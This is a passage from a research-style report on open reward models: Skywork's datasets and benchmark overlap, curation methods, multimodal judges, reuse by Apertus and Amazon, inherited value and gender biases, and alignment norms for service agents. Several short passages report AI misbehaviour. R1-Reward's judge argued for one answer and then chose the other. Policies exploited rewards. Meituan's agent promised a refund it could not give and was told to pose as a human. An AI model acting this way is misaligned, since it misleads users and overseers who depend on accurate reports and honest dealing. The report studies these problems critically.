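| Dataset | Training requests that match the test | Test requests with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, corrected version | 445 | 460 |
| The earlier 700,000-pair mixture | 15,349 | 800 |

The correction removed more than 90% of the matching training requests but only about a third of the matches on the test side. Liu and colleagues say the remaining overlap is scattered across many sources and probably harmless.

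Removing the overlap raised the smaller model's score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, even though a leaked test normally inflates scores. Removing every pair with a matching request gave almost the same results. The script matched only requests, and the team suspects that many of the removed pairs had labels that disagreed with RewardBench's. The overlap therefore probably didn't put Skywork at the top of the leaderboard. But the earlier mixture had even more overlap, and developers had used it to train several other models on the leaderboard, so the ranking as a whole was less independent than it looked.

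Further filtering and 20,000 extra pairs had raised the RewardBench scores to 95.5 and 96.8. The team didn't publish these higher-scoring models because it still had to test them in its own training pipeline and couldn't tell whether they judged better or had merely overfitted to the benchmark.

### Forty million pairs and two stages of selection

By 2025, a high RewardBench score had become weak evidence of a good reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open models and found that, above about 80, higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably mean higher scores on newer tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 were built on Skywork's first release or used very similar training data.

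For the second generation, the team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and called the collection SynPref-40M. Over 99% of the pairs contain machine-written text, and over 95% are in English. The team then selected pairs in two stages.

The first stage relied on people and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial it is, and what a good answer needs.
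2. Annotators check some of the pairs and label them. They can use search engines and AI models but must make the final decision themselves. The team calls the results gold data.
3. The team trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs labelled by AI, called silver data, and tests it on the gold data.
4. The system looks for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model finds difficult.
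5. Several language models label these new pairs by vote. Each sees similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The number of new pairs fetched for each gold pair depends on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The system fetches eight similar pairs when the reward model gets a pair wrong, three when it is right with a probability of 0.7, and one when it is right with a probability of 0.95. The AI judges therefore work mostly on the kinds of pairs where the reward model is weakest.

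This stage produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage filtered the rest without human review. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

Human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and a cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000, excluding the cost of running the AI judges and the 64 processors used for training. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without extra pay.

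### Quantity or quality?

The team compared several ways of choosing the data, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

| Selection method | Score | Score with reversed labels added |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 72.2 | – |
| AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Full method with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

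"Reversed labels" are pairs that the system rejected because the wrong response seemed to be marked as better. The team swapped the labels and put these pairs back. This added 4 points when people had guided the selection but only 0.3 when they hadn't, so human guidance seems to have made the system much better at identifying wrong labels.

Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the small starting set produced no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding more selected pairs still helped, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs.

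Most of the benefit of "human guidance" came from giving annotators the means to check the answers. In a test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI tools as well.

On objective questions, AI judges guided by human examples matched the gold labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. Annotators had used AI tools to make those labels, so the gap doesn't show that the AI judges were more accurate.

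Annotators had to follow set criteria for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels are more consistent but may leave out minority tastes.

### Eight models on seven benchmarks

The team released eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks include RewardBench and a harder successor. Others test how well a model matches human preferences, judges factual correctness, picks the best of several answers and avoids being swayed by attractive style.

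| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, based on Qwen3 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, based on Llama 3.1 | 85.8 |
| The same Llama model with reversed labels added | 88.6 |
| Best earlier open model, 70 billion | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 70.4 |
| All the AI judges used for labelling, combined | 86.0 |

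The team attributes the results mainly to its data, but the base model also mattered a lot. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 versions were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their scores differ by 6.5 points.

The Llama version nearly matched the combined judges that had labelled its data, at a small fraction of their running cost. It did better on human preferences and style, but worse on correctness. On JudgeBench's coding questions, for example, it scored 78.6%, while OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored 100%.

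The model's ability to ignore style is more impressive. RM-Bench includes hard cases in which the worse answer is written in the more attractive style. The Llama version chose the better answer in 86.5% of them, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

The team also trained policies with the reward model. A Llama policy averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the best first-generation model and 40.2 for Meta's own chat version. These results are stronger evidence of the reward model's quality than accuracy on fixed pairs, although AI judges score the benchmarks and may share some of the reward model's weaknesses.

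This time the team searched for overlap before training, then ran a stricter check on requests and responses together, which found no further copies. But even without copied questions, a reward model can gain an advantage on a benchmark that shares a source with its training data, because the benchmark then partly tests whether the model has learned patterns specific to that source. One of the benchmarks, PPE Preference, uses votes from the website Chatbot Arena. When the team trained reward models on individual public datasets, the two trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored highest on PPE Preference, at 69.4 and 67.1, though both scored poorly on average across all seven benchmarks.

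The 2025 comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also out of date. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was still competitive with much newer prompted models on E-GenRM's 2026 shopping benchmark, but that test covers only one subject.

### A Chinese benchmark with human labels

Only about 2.5% of Skywork's second collection is in Chinese. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark and a preference dataset for Chinese reward models. Five of its 12 authors list Xiaohongshu as their affiliation, and the others are at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the academy's university.

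The benchmark has 2,492 requests with five responses each. Annotators compare the responses in five overlapping groups of three. If their choices form a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a program treats the three as tied and ranks the rest around them. About a fifth of the human judgements conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26% to 32% of GPT-4o's.

The training data contains 37,618 comparisons labelled by people and 332,370 labelled by GPT-4o. The team trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's. They also balanced the data so that the longer response didn't win too often. The table shows how a 72-billion-parameter model performed when trained on different parts of the data. The Chinese benchmark score averages the share of comparisons the model gets right and the share of requests for which it gets every comparison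 right.

| Training data | Chinese benchmark | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 64.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o labels, unfiltered | 54.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 63.4% | 91.7% |
| Human and filtered GPT-4o labels | 65.7% | 91.9% |
| Best existing model, Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter version | 53.5% | 93.8% |

Human labels make up only a tenth of the comparisons, but training on them alone scored within 1 point of training on the full dataset on the Chinese benchmark. That benchmark favours the human labels, because annotators followed the same procedure for both. But filtering GPT-4o's data with a model trained on human labels also improved results on RewardBench, an outside test in English, so the benefit of human labels isn't limited to that procedure.

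The paper also tested existing Chinese and English datasets. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the best English dataset, was better at judging Chinese answers than one trained on the best Chinese dataset, so the quality of the data available to Chinese developers had mattered more than its language.

### Critiques of pictures and video

A general assistant on a video service would have to answer questions about pictures and clips, and a text-only reward model can't check those answers. Skywork has published Skywork-VL Reward (2025) for this purpose, and Kuaishou has contributed to two related projects.

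*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset and a reward model. Only four of the 20 authors list Kuaishou as an affiliation, and most of the others come from Chinese universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The lead author is from that institute and did the work as an intern at Kuaishou.

The team reduced 10 million examples to about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking the responses and writing down their reasons. Long questions about images took them over eight minutes each on average. If all the responses were bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to create a worse one. This work produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

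The reward model first writes a critique of a response. A separate layer then reads the question, response and critique and outputs a score. This combines the written reasons of a generative reward model with the single number of a scalar one. Training adds the two losses:

total loss = loss for predicting the critique + Bradley–Terry loss for the scores

The annotators' notes were too short to make good training examples, so the team had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims. On the team's benchmark, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 75% without critiques to 79% with the original notes and 85% with the expanded ones. When the team gave the model the human critiques during the test, accuracy reached 93%. Many of the model's errors therefore seem to come from writing the critiques rather than from turning them into a score.

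That benchmark has only 170 pairs, drawn from the same collection as the training data. On the outside benchmark VL-RewardBench, the model averaged 50.2%, well below GPT-4o's 62.4%. Zhang and colleagues say it performs comparably to GPT-4o or better on both benchmarks, but it does so only on their own benchmark.

The team then used the reward model to adjust DPO for each pair:

β = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − exp(−k × gap)))

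Here the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores, and w and k control the size and speed of the adjustment. With β₀ at 0.1 and both w and k at 0.5, a gap of 2 gives a β of about 0.13, and β never exceeds 0.15. The aim is to give clear preferences more influence without letting them dominate. After a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with the dataset and this method, its rate of unsafe behaviour on the team's safety tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%.

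### Teaching the judge to reason

Kuaishou was more heavily involved in the next project, *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with 12 of the 18 authors. The team trained a judge that takes two responses together, reasons about them and chooses one. They used 200,000 pairs, about half from MM-RLHF and half from other public datasets.

GPT-4o first wrote example judgements for the model to imitate. The team then used reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, those that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly on its first attempt. But rewarding only the final choice led to an odd fault, in which the model would argue that the second response was better and then choose the first. The team therefore added a check by another model on whether the reasoning supports the choice:

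reward = correct choice × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × correct format

If each term is 1 or 0, a correct, consistent and well-formatted judgement earns 2. A correct choice with contradictory reasoning earns 1.5, and a consistent argument for the wrong answer earns 0.5. Because of the multiplication, the model gains no extra reward for arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The consistency check doesn't establish that the reasoning is true or that it caused the choice.

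The team also had to prevent training from collapsing when nearly every judgement was right. If 255 of 256 judgements get a reward of 1 and the last gets 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong judgement an advantage of about −16. The team's method ignores any advantage above 3 or below −3. This keeps training stable, but in this example the model learns nothing directly from the wrong judgement.

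R1-Reward scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for the best earlier open model, and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, where the best competitors scored 71.9%. Running the model 15 times and taking the majority judgement raised these scores to 76.5% and 83.3%.

At least one of the model's 15 attempts was right for almost every pair, which the paper suggests means the model could classify every pair correctly. But random guessing between two answers would also be right at least once in 15 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. R1-Reward's training data includes all the MM-RLHF pairs the team used as its source, so the model's score on MM-RLHF's benchmark is a fair test only if those pairs exclude the benchmark's questions.

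### What the companies shared

| Project | Shared | Kept back or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | Two models and both versions of the preference data | Stronger models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Eight models | The paper doesn't clearly say whether the full preference data is public |
| Cheems | Benchmark and preference data | Which service the users' requests came from |
| MM-RLHF | Preference data | Records of what Kuaishou's users watch |
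| R1-Reward | Code; the preference pairs come from public datasets | Records of what Kuaishou's users watch |

None of these projects trained on records of clicks, purchases or viewing, whereas E-GenRM was trained on a month of activity in the Taobao app. The open models reflect general ideas of a good answer and reveal little about what the companies reward in their own shops, feeds and advertising systems.

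Cheems comes closest to sharing data from users. Its requests include real queries "collected from production environments". The paper's ethics statement discusses the risk that releasing them could expose readers to harmful content, but not whether the people who wrote the queries agreed to their release. Skywork's second team scanned its public data for personal information and flagged about 28,000 pairs, or 0.07%. A closer check of the more serious cases found mostly indirect identifiers such as ages and invented usernames.

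Permission to use a reward model commercially can also depend on several licences. Liu and colleagues say they used only sources that allow redistribution and recorded each source's terms. But a reward model starts from someone else's base model, and those based on Llama remain subject to Meta's conditions. A company that wants to use one in a product has to check the terms of the version it downloads.

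### Why give a reward model away?

The papers mostly give research motives. Liu and colleagues say they published the first Skywork models and data to encourage further work on reward models. They also say that using public data would make their methods transparent and reproducible. Wen and colleagues want to narrow the gap between Chinese and English reward models. These motives don't explain why an advertising or content company should pay for the work.

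Companies probably release reward models partly for reputation, though this is an inference. The abstract of the first Skywork paper mentions that its model topped the leaderboard and that other leading models used its data. A unit without a famous chatbot can become known among researchers this way. Hiring may matter too. Meituan's recruiters have used LongCat's ambitions to attract graduates, and an intern led MM-RLHF. Joint projects like MM-RLHF let companies work with researchers they might later hire.

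Companies can also benefit from outside scrutiny. RewardBench's maintainers found the overlap in Skywork's data, and the corrected version produced slightly better models. Outsiders can find such problems much more easily when a company releases its data as well as its weights.

Kunlun probably loses little commercially from these releases. It doesn't depend on selling reward models, and a rival that downloads one built from public data learns nothing about Kunlun's customers. Alibaba would give away much more by publishing the shopping histories behind E-GenRM, and would put its customers' privacy at risk.

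Reputation can't be the only motive, however. Publishing the stronger models from 2024 would have raised Skywork's best RewardBench score by 2.5 points, but the team held them back because it didn't yet trust the improvement.

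## Reusing a released reward model and tracing its spread

Once Skywork releases a reward model, other teams can train a chatbot with it, select data with it, compare it with their own, or build a new reward model from its weights or preference pairs. They don't have to tell Skywork, so outsiders can trace this reuse only when adopters publish what they did. The most useful reports give the exact version of the reward model and explain what the team scored with it.

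### Apertus sends its questions down two routes

Apertus is a pair of public language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. After teaching the models to follow instructions, the team needed rewards for responses to about 450,000 requests.

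The team first had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sort the requests into uncontroversial ones, which mostly have a technical, factual or mathematical answer that doesn't depend on ideology, and contested ones, whose answers are shaped by political, moral or cultural commitments and often can't be neutral. After adding some value-laden conversations from other collections, the team had 380,537 uncontroversial requests and 72,698 contested ones.

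The team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score the responses to the uncontroversial requests. It reasons that existing reward models broadly reflect correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, standards that people don't dispute on most topics. It also notes that the model ranked highly on benchmarks in summer 2025.

For each request, five Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate responses, and Apertus wrote ten more. The team scored them all with the reward model and used the scores to choose two as training data. One had to score higher than all ten of Apertus's own responses, and the other had to score below the bottom fifth of them.

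Skywork's raw scores aren't comparable between requests, so the team converted each score into a rank, r. This is the share of Apertus's ten responses that scored no higher. The training method, called QRPO, then minimises:

loss = (r − β × log Z − β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference model's probability of it))²

Z is a constant determined by β. The loss is zero when the policy has changed the response's probability by the target amount for its rank. At the team's average β of about 0.03, a top-ranked response should become about 33 times as likely as before, one with a rank of 0.9 should stay roughly as likely, and one with a rank of 0.8 should become about 24 times less likely. The order of Skywork's scores near the top therefore matters a great deal, but the size of the gaps between them has no effect.

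The team handled contested requests separately because ready-made reward models generally don't account for the values of a particular population. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The team then gave Qwen3-32B the charter and had it rate each response from 1 to 9. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 makes 7.4. Qwen then compared the five best responses in pairs, and the team used the results in the same training method.

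To check the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents. On average, 97.3% of those who gave a non-neutral answer agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. But few people would object to a chatbot that uses verified facts or prevents harm. Applying such principles to a real dispute is harder, and the team didn't ask respondents whether they agreed with Qwen's ratings. The team tested the judge on responses that Qwen itself had made worse step by step, but this is also weak evidence that the judge rates responses as Swiss residents would.

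The division between the routes is also imprecise. The sorting model matched human labels on 73% of 800 test requests, and any two human labellers agreed only 66% of the time, so some contested requests probably went to Skywork's reward model. Apertus's developers publish their data scripts, code and checkpoints so that others can audit each step, but the step that uses this reward model depends on 26 million preference pairs that Skywork may not have released.

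### Amazon uses the borrowed reward last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Amazon trained directly against another reward model from the same Skywork series. The language model shares a name with Amazon's shopping assistant, but none of its eight training stages is specific to shopping. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. They ordered the stages largely by how easily the model could exploit the reward, with checks on mathematics and code early and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B last. They chose an open reward model so that others could reproduce the work and to avoid needing new human labels.

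It was hard to find requests that the reward model could judge well. The team first used it to score three public preference datasets:

| Dataset | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

When the team trained on HelpSteer3's requests, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. This happened even though HelpSteer3 had the widest gap, which might suggest that the reward model was best suited to it. Requests with complex instructions or agent tasks didn't work either, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the constraints. The team settled on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic, after removing records with missing, empty or degenerate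 responses. Before that clean-up, training on it had noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following.

The finished stage used GRPO, with a penalty for overlong responses. It raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these results, so they don't just reflect the Skywork model's own scores. In the team's own monitoring, mathematics and instruction-following scores changed by at most 1.3 points, but the score on the search benchmark Seal-0 fell from 54.0 to 51.4. The developer's own chat version of GLM-4.5-Air still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Chang and colleagues don't report running the same stage with a different reward model, so the gains show that Skywork's model was useful but not that it was the best choice.

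### Baselines, checkpoints and second-hand data

Many papers that name a Skywork model use it only for comparison. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces a reward model called POLAR and trains the same policies with POLAR and with competing reward models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model raised its AlpacaEval score from 23.7 to 50.0 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 42.3 to 39.8. Training it with the larger POLAR model raised the scores to 72.3 and 62.0. A count of papers that use Skywork would not distinguish this paper, which proposes a replacement, from the Apertus report.

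Other developers have built new reward models from Skywork's. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM, which starts from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaces the final layer. The new layer scores several qualities, estimates its own uncertainty and combines the results into a reward.

INF-ORM reuses the data instead. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) explains that INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o label how much better the preferred response was in each pair from Skywork's first preference dataset. They then gave pairs with a clearer winner more weight in training. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. When Skywork (2025) announced its second generation, it named INF-ORM as the best existing open reward model.

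The version of the data also matters, because a model built on the original dataset could have inherited its overlap with RewardBench. INF-ORM's developers used the corrected dataset, which, according to Skywork's model card, leaves out 4,957 pairs.

These relationships are easy to miss. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading reward models from the September 2025 RewardBench leaderboard. Three are Skywork's own, URM starts from a Skywork model, and at least two models in the GRM series were trained further on Skywork's data. A seventh, ArmoRM, is related in the opposite direction, because it labelled most of Skywork's first dataset. When several of these models agree, the agreement may come from a shared source.

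The list correctly gives Llama 3.1 as URM's base model but omits the Skywork checkpoint between the two. It gives Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 as the bases of two QRM models but doesn't show whether those models were also built from a Skywork checkpoint.

A reward model's use in data filtering is even harder to trace. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used FsfairX, a reward model not made by Skywork, to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the existing label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. They used its scores, along with ratings of the requests, to assemble UltraMix, a dataset that is 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. Training a policy on UltraMix with DPO uses no reward model, but FsfairX's scores helped determine which pairs the policy learns from.

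| Use | Evidence that would establish it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The version, the requests it scored and the training method | Apertus, Rufus-Air |
| Data filter | The scores and the rule for keeping or dropping data | Apertus, UltraMix |
| Baseline | Results in a comparison | POLAR, AdaJudge |
| Starting checkpoint | A named parent model, or closely matching weights | URM |
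| Preference data | A named dataset and version, or matching records | INF-ORM, GRM |

### What downloads and citations count

Skywork reported more than 750,000 downloads of its first-generation models and data in the nine months to July 2025. This is the company's own total from a press release, and it works out to about 83,000 a month. A year later, one of those models was still getting nearly as many by itself. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded the Hugging Face counts for five reward models on 27 July 2026:

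| Model | RewardBench score | Downloads in 30 days | Citations of its paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.0 | 84 | No paper |
| Skywork, 8 billion, corrected version | 92.8 | 77,305 | 318 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90.5 | 42,101 | 400 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 87.6 | 634 | 417 |
| Eurus, 7 billion | 83.2 | 437 | 208 |

The models rank differently by citations, downloads and benchmark score. InternLM2 has the most citations but less than 1% of Skywork's downloads, perhaps because many people cite its paper for the other language models it covers. INF-ORM has the highest benchmark score but hardly any downloads. At 70 billion parameters, it costs much more to run.

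A download count is also a poor measure of how people use the files. A test script that fetches the model for every run can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that saves one copy and trains with it for a year may add only one. Skywork's count also leaves out people who use its work through a derived model such as URM, which an undated Hugging Face page lists with 62,006 downloads in a month.

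### Borrowing from larger developers

Applied labs also borrow methods from frontier developers. Meituan used DeepSeek's critique-tuning method in its customer-service model, and many of the teams in earlier sections train with DeepSeek's GRPO. Adopting a method like GRPO transfers few of its inventor's values, because the borrower decides what to reward.

Taobao also borrowed judgements, training E-GenRM to copy criteria and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Sun and colleagues adapted the overall procedure, including training on especially hard pairs, from an earlier personalised reward model called P-GenRM.

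Amazon's team trained Rufus-Air on public datasets containing responses written by models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI, among others, though it used no teacher model of its own. Rufus-Air also relies on the GLM base model, Anthropic's conversations and Skywork's reward model, so it draws on the work of at least seven other developers. If it turned out to flatter its users, Amazon would have many possible sources to check.

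### Values that come with the base model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and Christian and colleagues show that some of that model's leanings survive the training on preferences. They gave the ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for each one-word answer from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Some words concern agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "freedom" and "success", and others concern communion (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "family".

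Across 27 versions of the question, the six reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the four built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The difference is medium-sized. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

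The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To compare two language models, they gave each word this score:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma answers with the word, and q is the probability that Llama does. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.35. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to use. For example, a nonsense word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a large ratio but a score close to zero. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

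The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting with one based on a small Llama model and one based on a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference. A third reward model, based on Qwen2.5, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

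The study measured reward models' scores for single words, not the behaviour of chatbots trained with them, so the practical effect could be small. But it gives adopters a reason to consider values as well as accuracy when choosing a base model. Apertus used a Llama-based Skywork model and Amazon used a Qwen-based one. Both reward models were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, but they may have pushed the two chatbots toward different values. The study didn't test either reward model, and training on that much data may have removed much of the difference.

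Apertus's separate route for contested topics wouldn't necessarily catch this kind of leaning. If someone asks for help deciding whether to take a better job far from their parents, a sorting model could easily class the question as ordinary advice, and the reward model would then help decide whether the answer stresses the career or the family. Before adopting a reward model, a team could write pairs of equally good answers to such questions and check whether the model consistently scores one kind higher.

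### Did Skywork add biases of its own?

Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's data and on an unrelated collection, and found that the choice made little difference to the gap between base models on agency and communion. This is the right kind of test because it changes the data while keeping the base model the same. But it covers only two kinds of value and only Skywork's first dataset.

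The evidence on gender is less clear. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a technician telling a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored the male version higher in about 73% of 240 pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence, the figure fell to about 61%. INF-ORM, which uses a base model from the same family and nearly the same preference data, scored the male version higher in only 53% of pairs, close enough to an even split that it could be chance.

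The researchers suggest that this bias depends largely on the individual training run. INF-ORM is also much larger and weights its pairs differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The researchers also didn't measure the bias of Skywork's base model before reward training, so it's unclear how much of the bias Skywork added.

On a second test, Skywork's model chose a gender stereotype over its opposite in about 64% of pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 leaned significantly toward gender stereotypes and none leaned the other way. ArmoRM leaned most strongly toward them among the five models the researchers examined closely. It could have passed some of this leaning on to Skywork's model through its labels, but nobody has tested that.

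In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) look for biases that nobody thought to test. Their method follows a policy through training, has a language model propose plain descriptions of what is changing, and keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward. They tried it on a small second-generation Skywork model. A new policy trained only on the discovered goals earned more than 90% of the original policy's Skywork score. That percentage is hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

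In a separate experiment, the method showed that a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also encouraged more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts. That was an older reward model based on GPT-2, so the finding isn't evidence against Skywork. If the method detected such a goal in a Skywork model, it still wouldn't show whether the goal came from the base model or from Skywork's data.

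None of the three studies tested whether Skywork's models favour Kunlun's products or treat Chinese political topics differently. Outsiders could test the released models for either, but to find the source of any bias they found, they would need to retrain the same base model on different data. For the second generation, that requires access to Skywork's 26 million pairs.

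## Judging the practice by alignment norms

A company can trace where its reward model's standards came from and still have to decide whose side the finished agent should take. A customer with a cold meal wants compensation, and the company running the agent would often prefer not to pay it. Alignment researchers generally expect an AI system to be honest with people and not to manipulate them, even when its operator would gain. To judge whether a commercial system meets that expectation, a reader can ask five questions:

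1. Whose preferences does the reward measure? Buyers, annotators, managers and simulated customers can all supply labels, and they may disagree.
2. What should the agent do when the company's interest and the user's differ?
3. Which harms did the team test for, and would the tests detect harm to a small group?
4. What did the company tell the people whose data it used, and what does it tell the people who use the agent?
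5. Who can object to a decision, and can the person who reviews the objection change it?

### What the papers answer

The published papers mostly answer the first question and say little about the others. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, the Meituan paper on the voucher agent, has a two-sentence impact statement, which says the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The wording is almost identical to a default statement that the machine-learning conference ICML offers to authors, so it reveals little about what the team considered. One obvious risk is that an agent trained to give fewer vouchers will refuse customers with good claims.

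The E-GenRM paper by Sun and colleagues has no ethics, limitations or impact section. Tong and colleagues were more open about Taobao Shangou's advertising model, naming merchants and couriers as people it might disadvantage.

A much smaller company gives the fullest answers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a website sales agent sold by AISO Boost, the Israeli company Tannenbaum founded. The company trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations, which it says it collected with users' consent and stripped of identifying details. An audit of 2,500 conversations found personal information remaining in four (0.16%). Javo introduces itself as an AI and passes customers to a person on request. Tannenbaum lists the results that would have counted as failure, and acknowledges that the study had no registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

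| System | Whose preferences the reward measures | Results reported on possible harms | Ethics, limitations or impact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GenRM | Taobao's buyers, through their purchases | No returns or complaints | None |
| InteractCS-RL | A simulated customer and a conduct judge, within a company limit | Conduct scores, but not whether eligible customers got vouchers | Names no specific consequence |
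| TS-GEAR | Users who clicked or ordered | None for users, merchants or couriers | Names risks to merchants and couriers |
| Javo | Customers who moved towards a purchase | Returns, cancellations, complaints, false claims and pressure tactics | Covers consent, disclosure, vulnerable visitors and the author's conflict of interest |

A company may have reviewed a system without publishing a statement, but customers and outside researchers can't rely on a review they know nothing about.

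### Is Anthropic's constitution a fair standard?

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directly answers the second question. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, may restrict what it does for the users who talk to those products, often without giving a reason, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive or manipulate them against their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to help an operator break consumer-protection law at users' expense.

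Most of Anthropic's constitution would be an unreasonable standard for a voucher agent, because a delivery company doesn't need a long account of its agent's character and values. Anthropic wrote the document for general models that may be asked about anything from poetry to weapons, and says that some of its own specialised models don't fully fit it.

The rules on operators and users are a fair standard, however, because they address exactly the situation a service agent is in and take little effort to follow. Under these rules, Meituan may tell an agent not to issue refunds, and even set a budget for goodwill vouchers, but the agent may not promise a refund it can't give, which Meituan's agent did in a published example. Meituan's instruction to pose as a human employee would also be a problem if the agent still claimed to be human when a customer sincerely asked.

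A shop that builds its assistant on Claude also has to accept rules written by Anthropic. When Meituan trains its own service model, it is both developer and operator, so no outside developer limits how the model can treat customers to serve Meituan's business goals. Anthropic isn't neutral, since operators are its customers, but it would damage its own reputation if it let a shop use Claude to cheat people.

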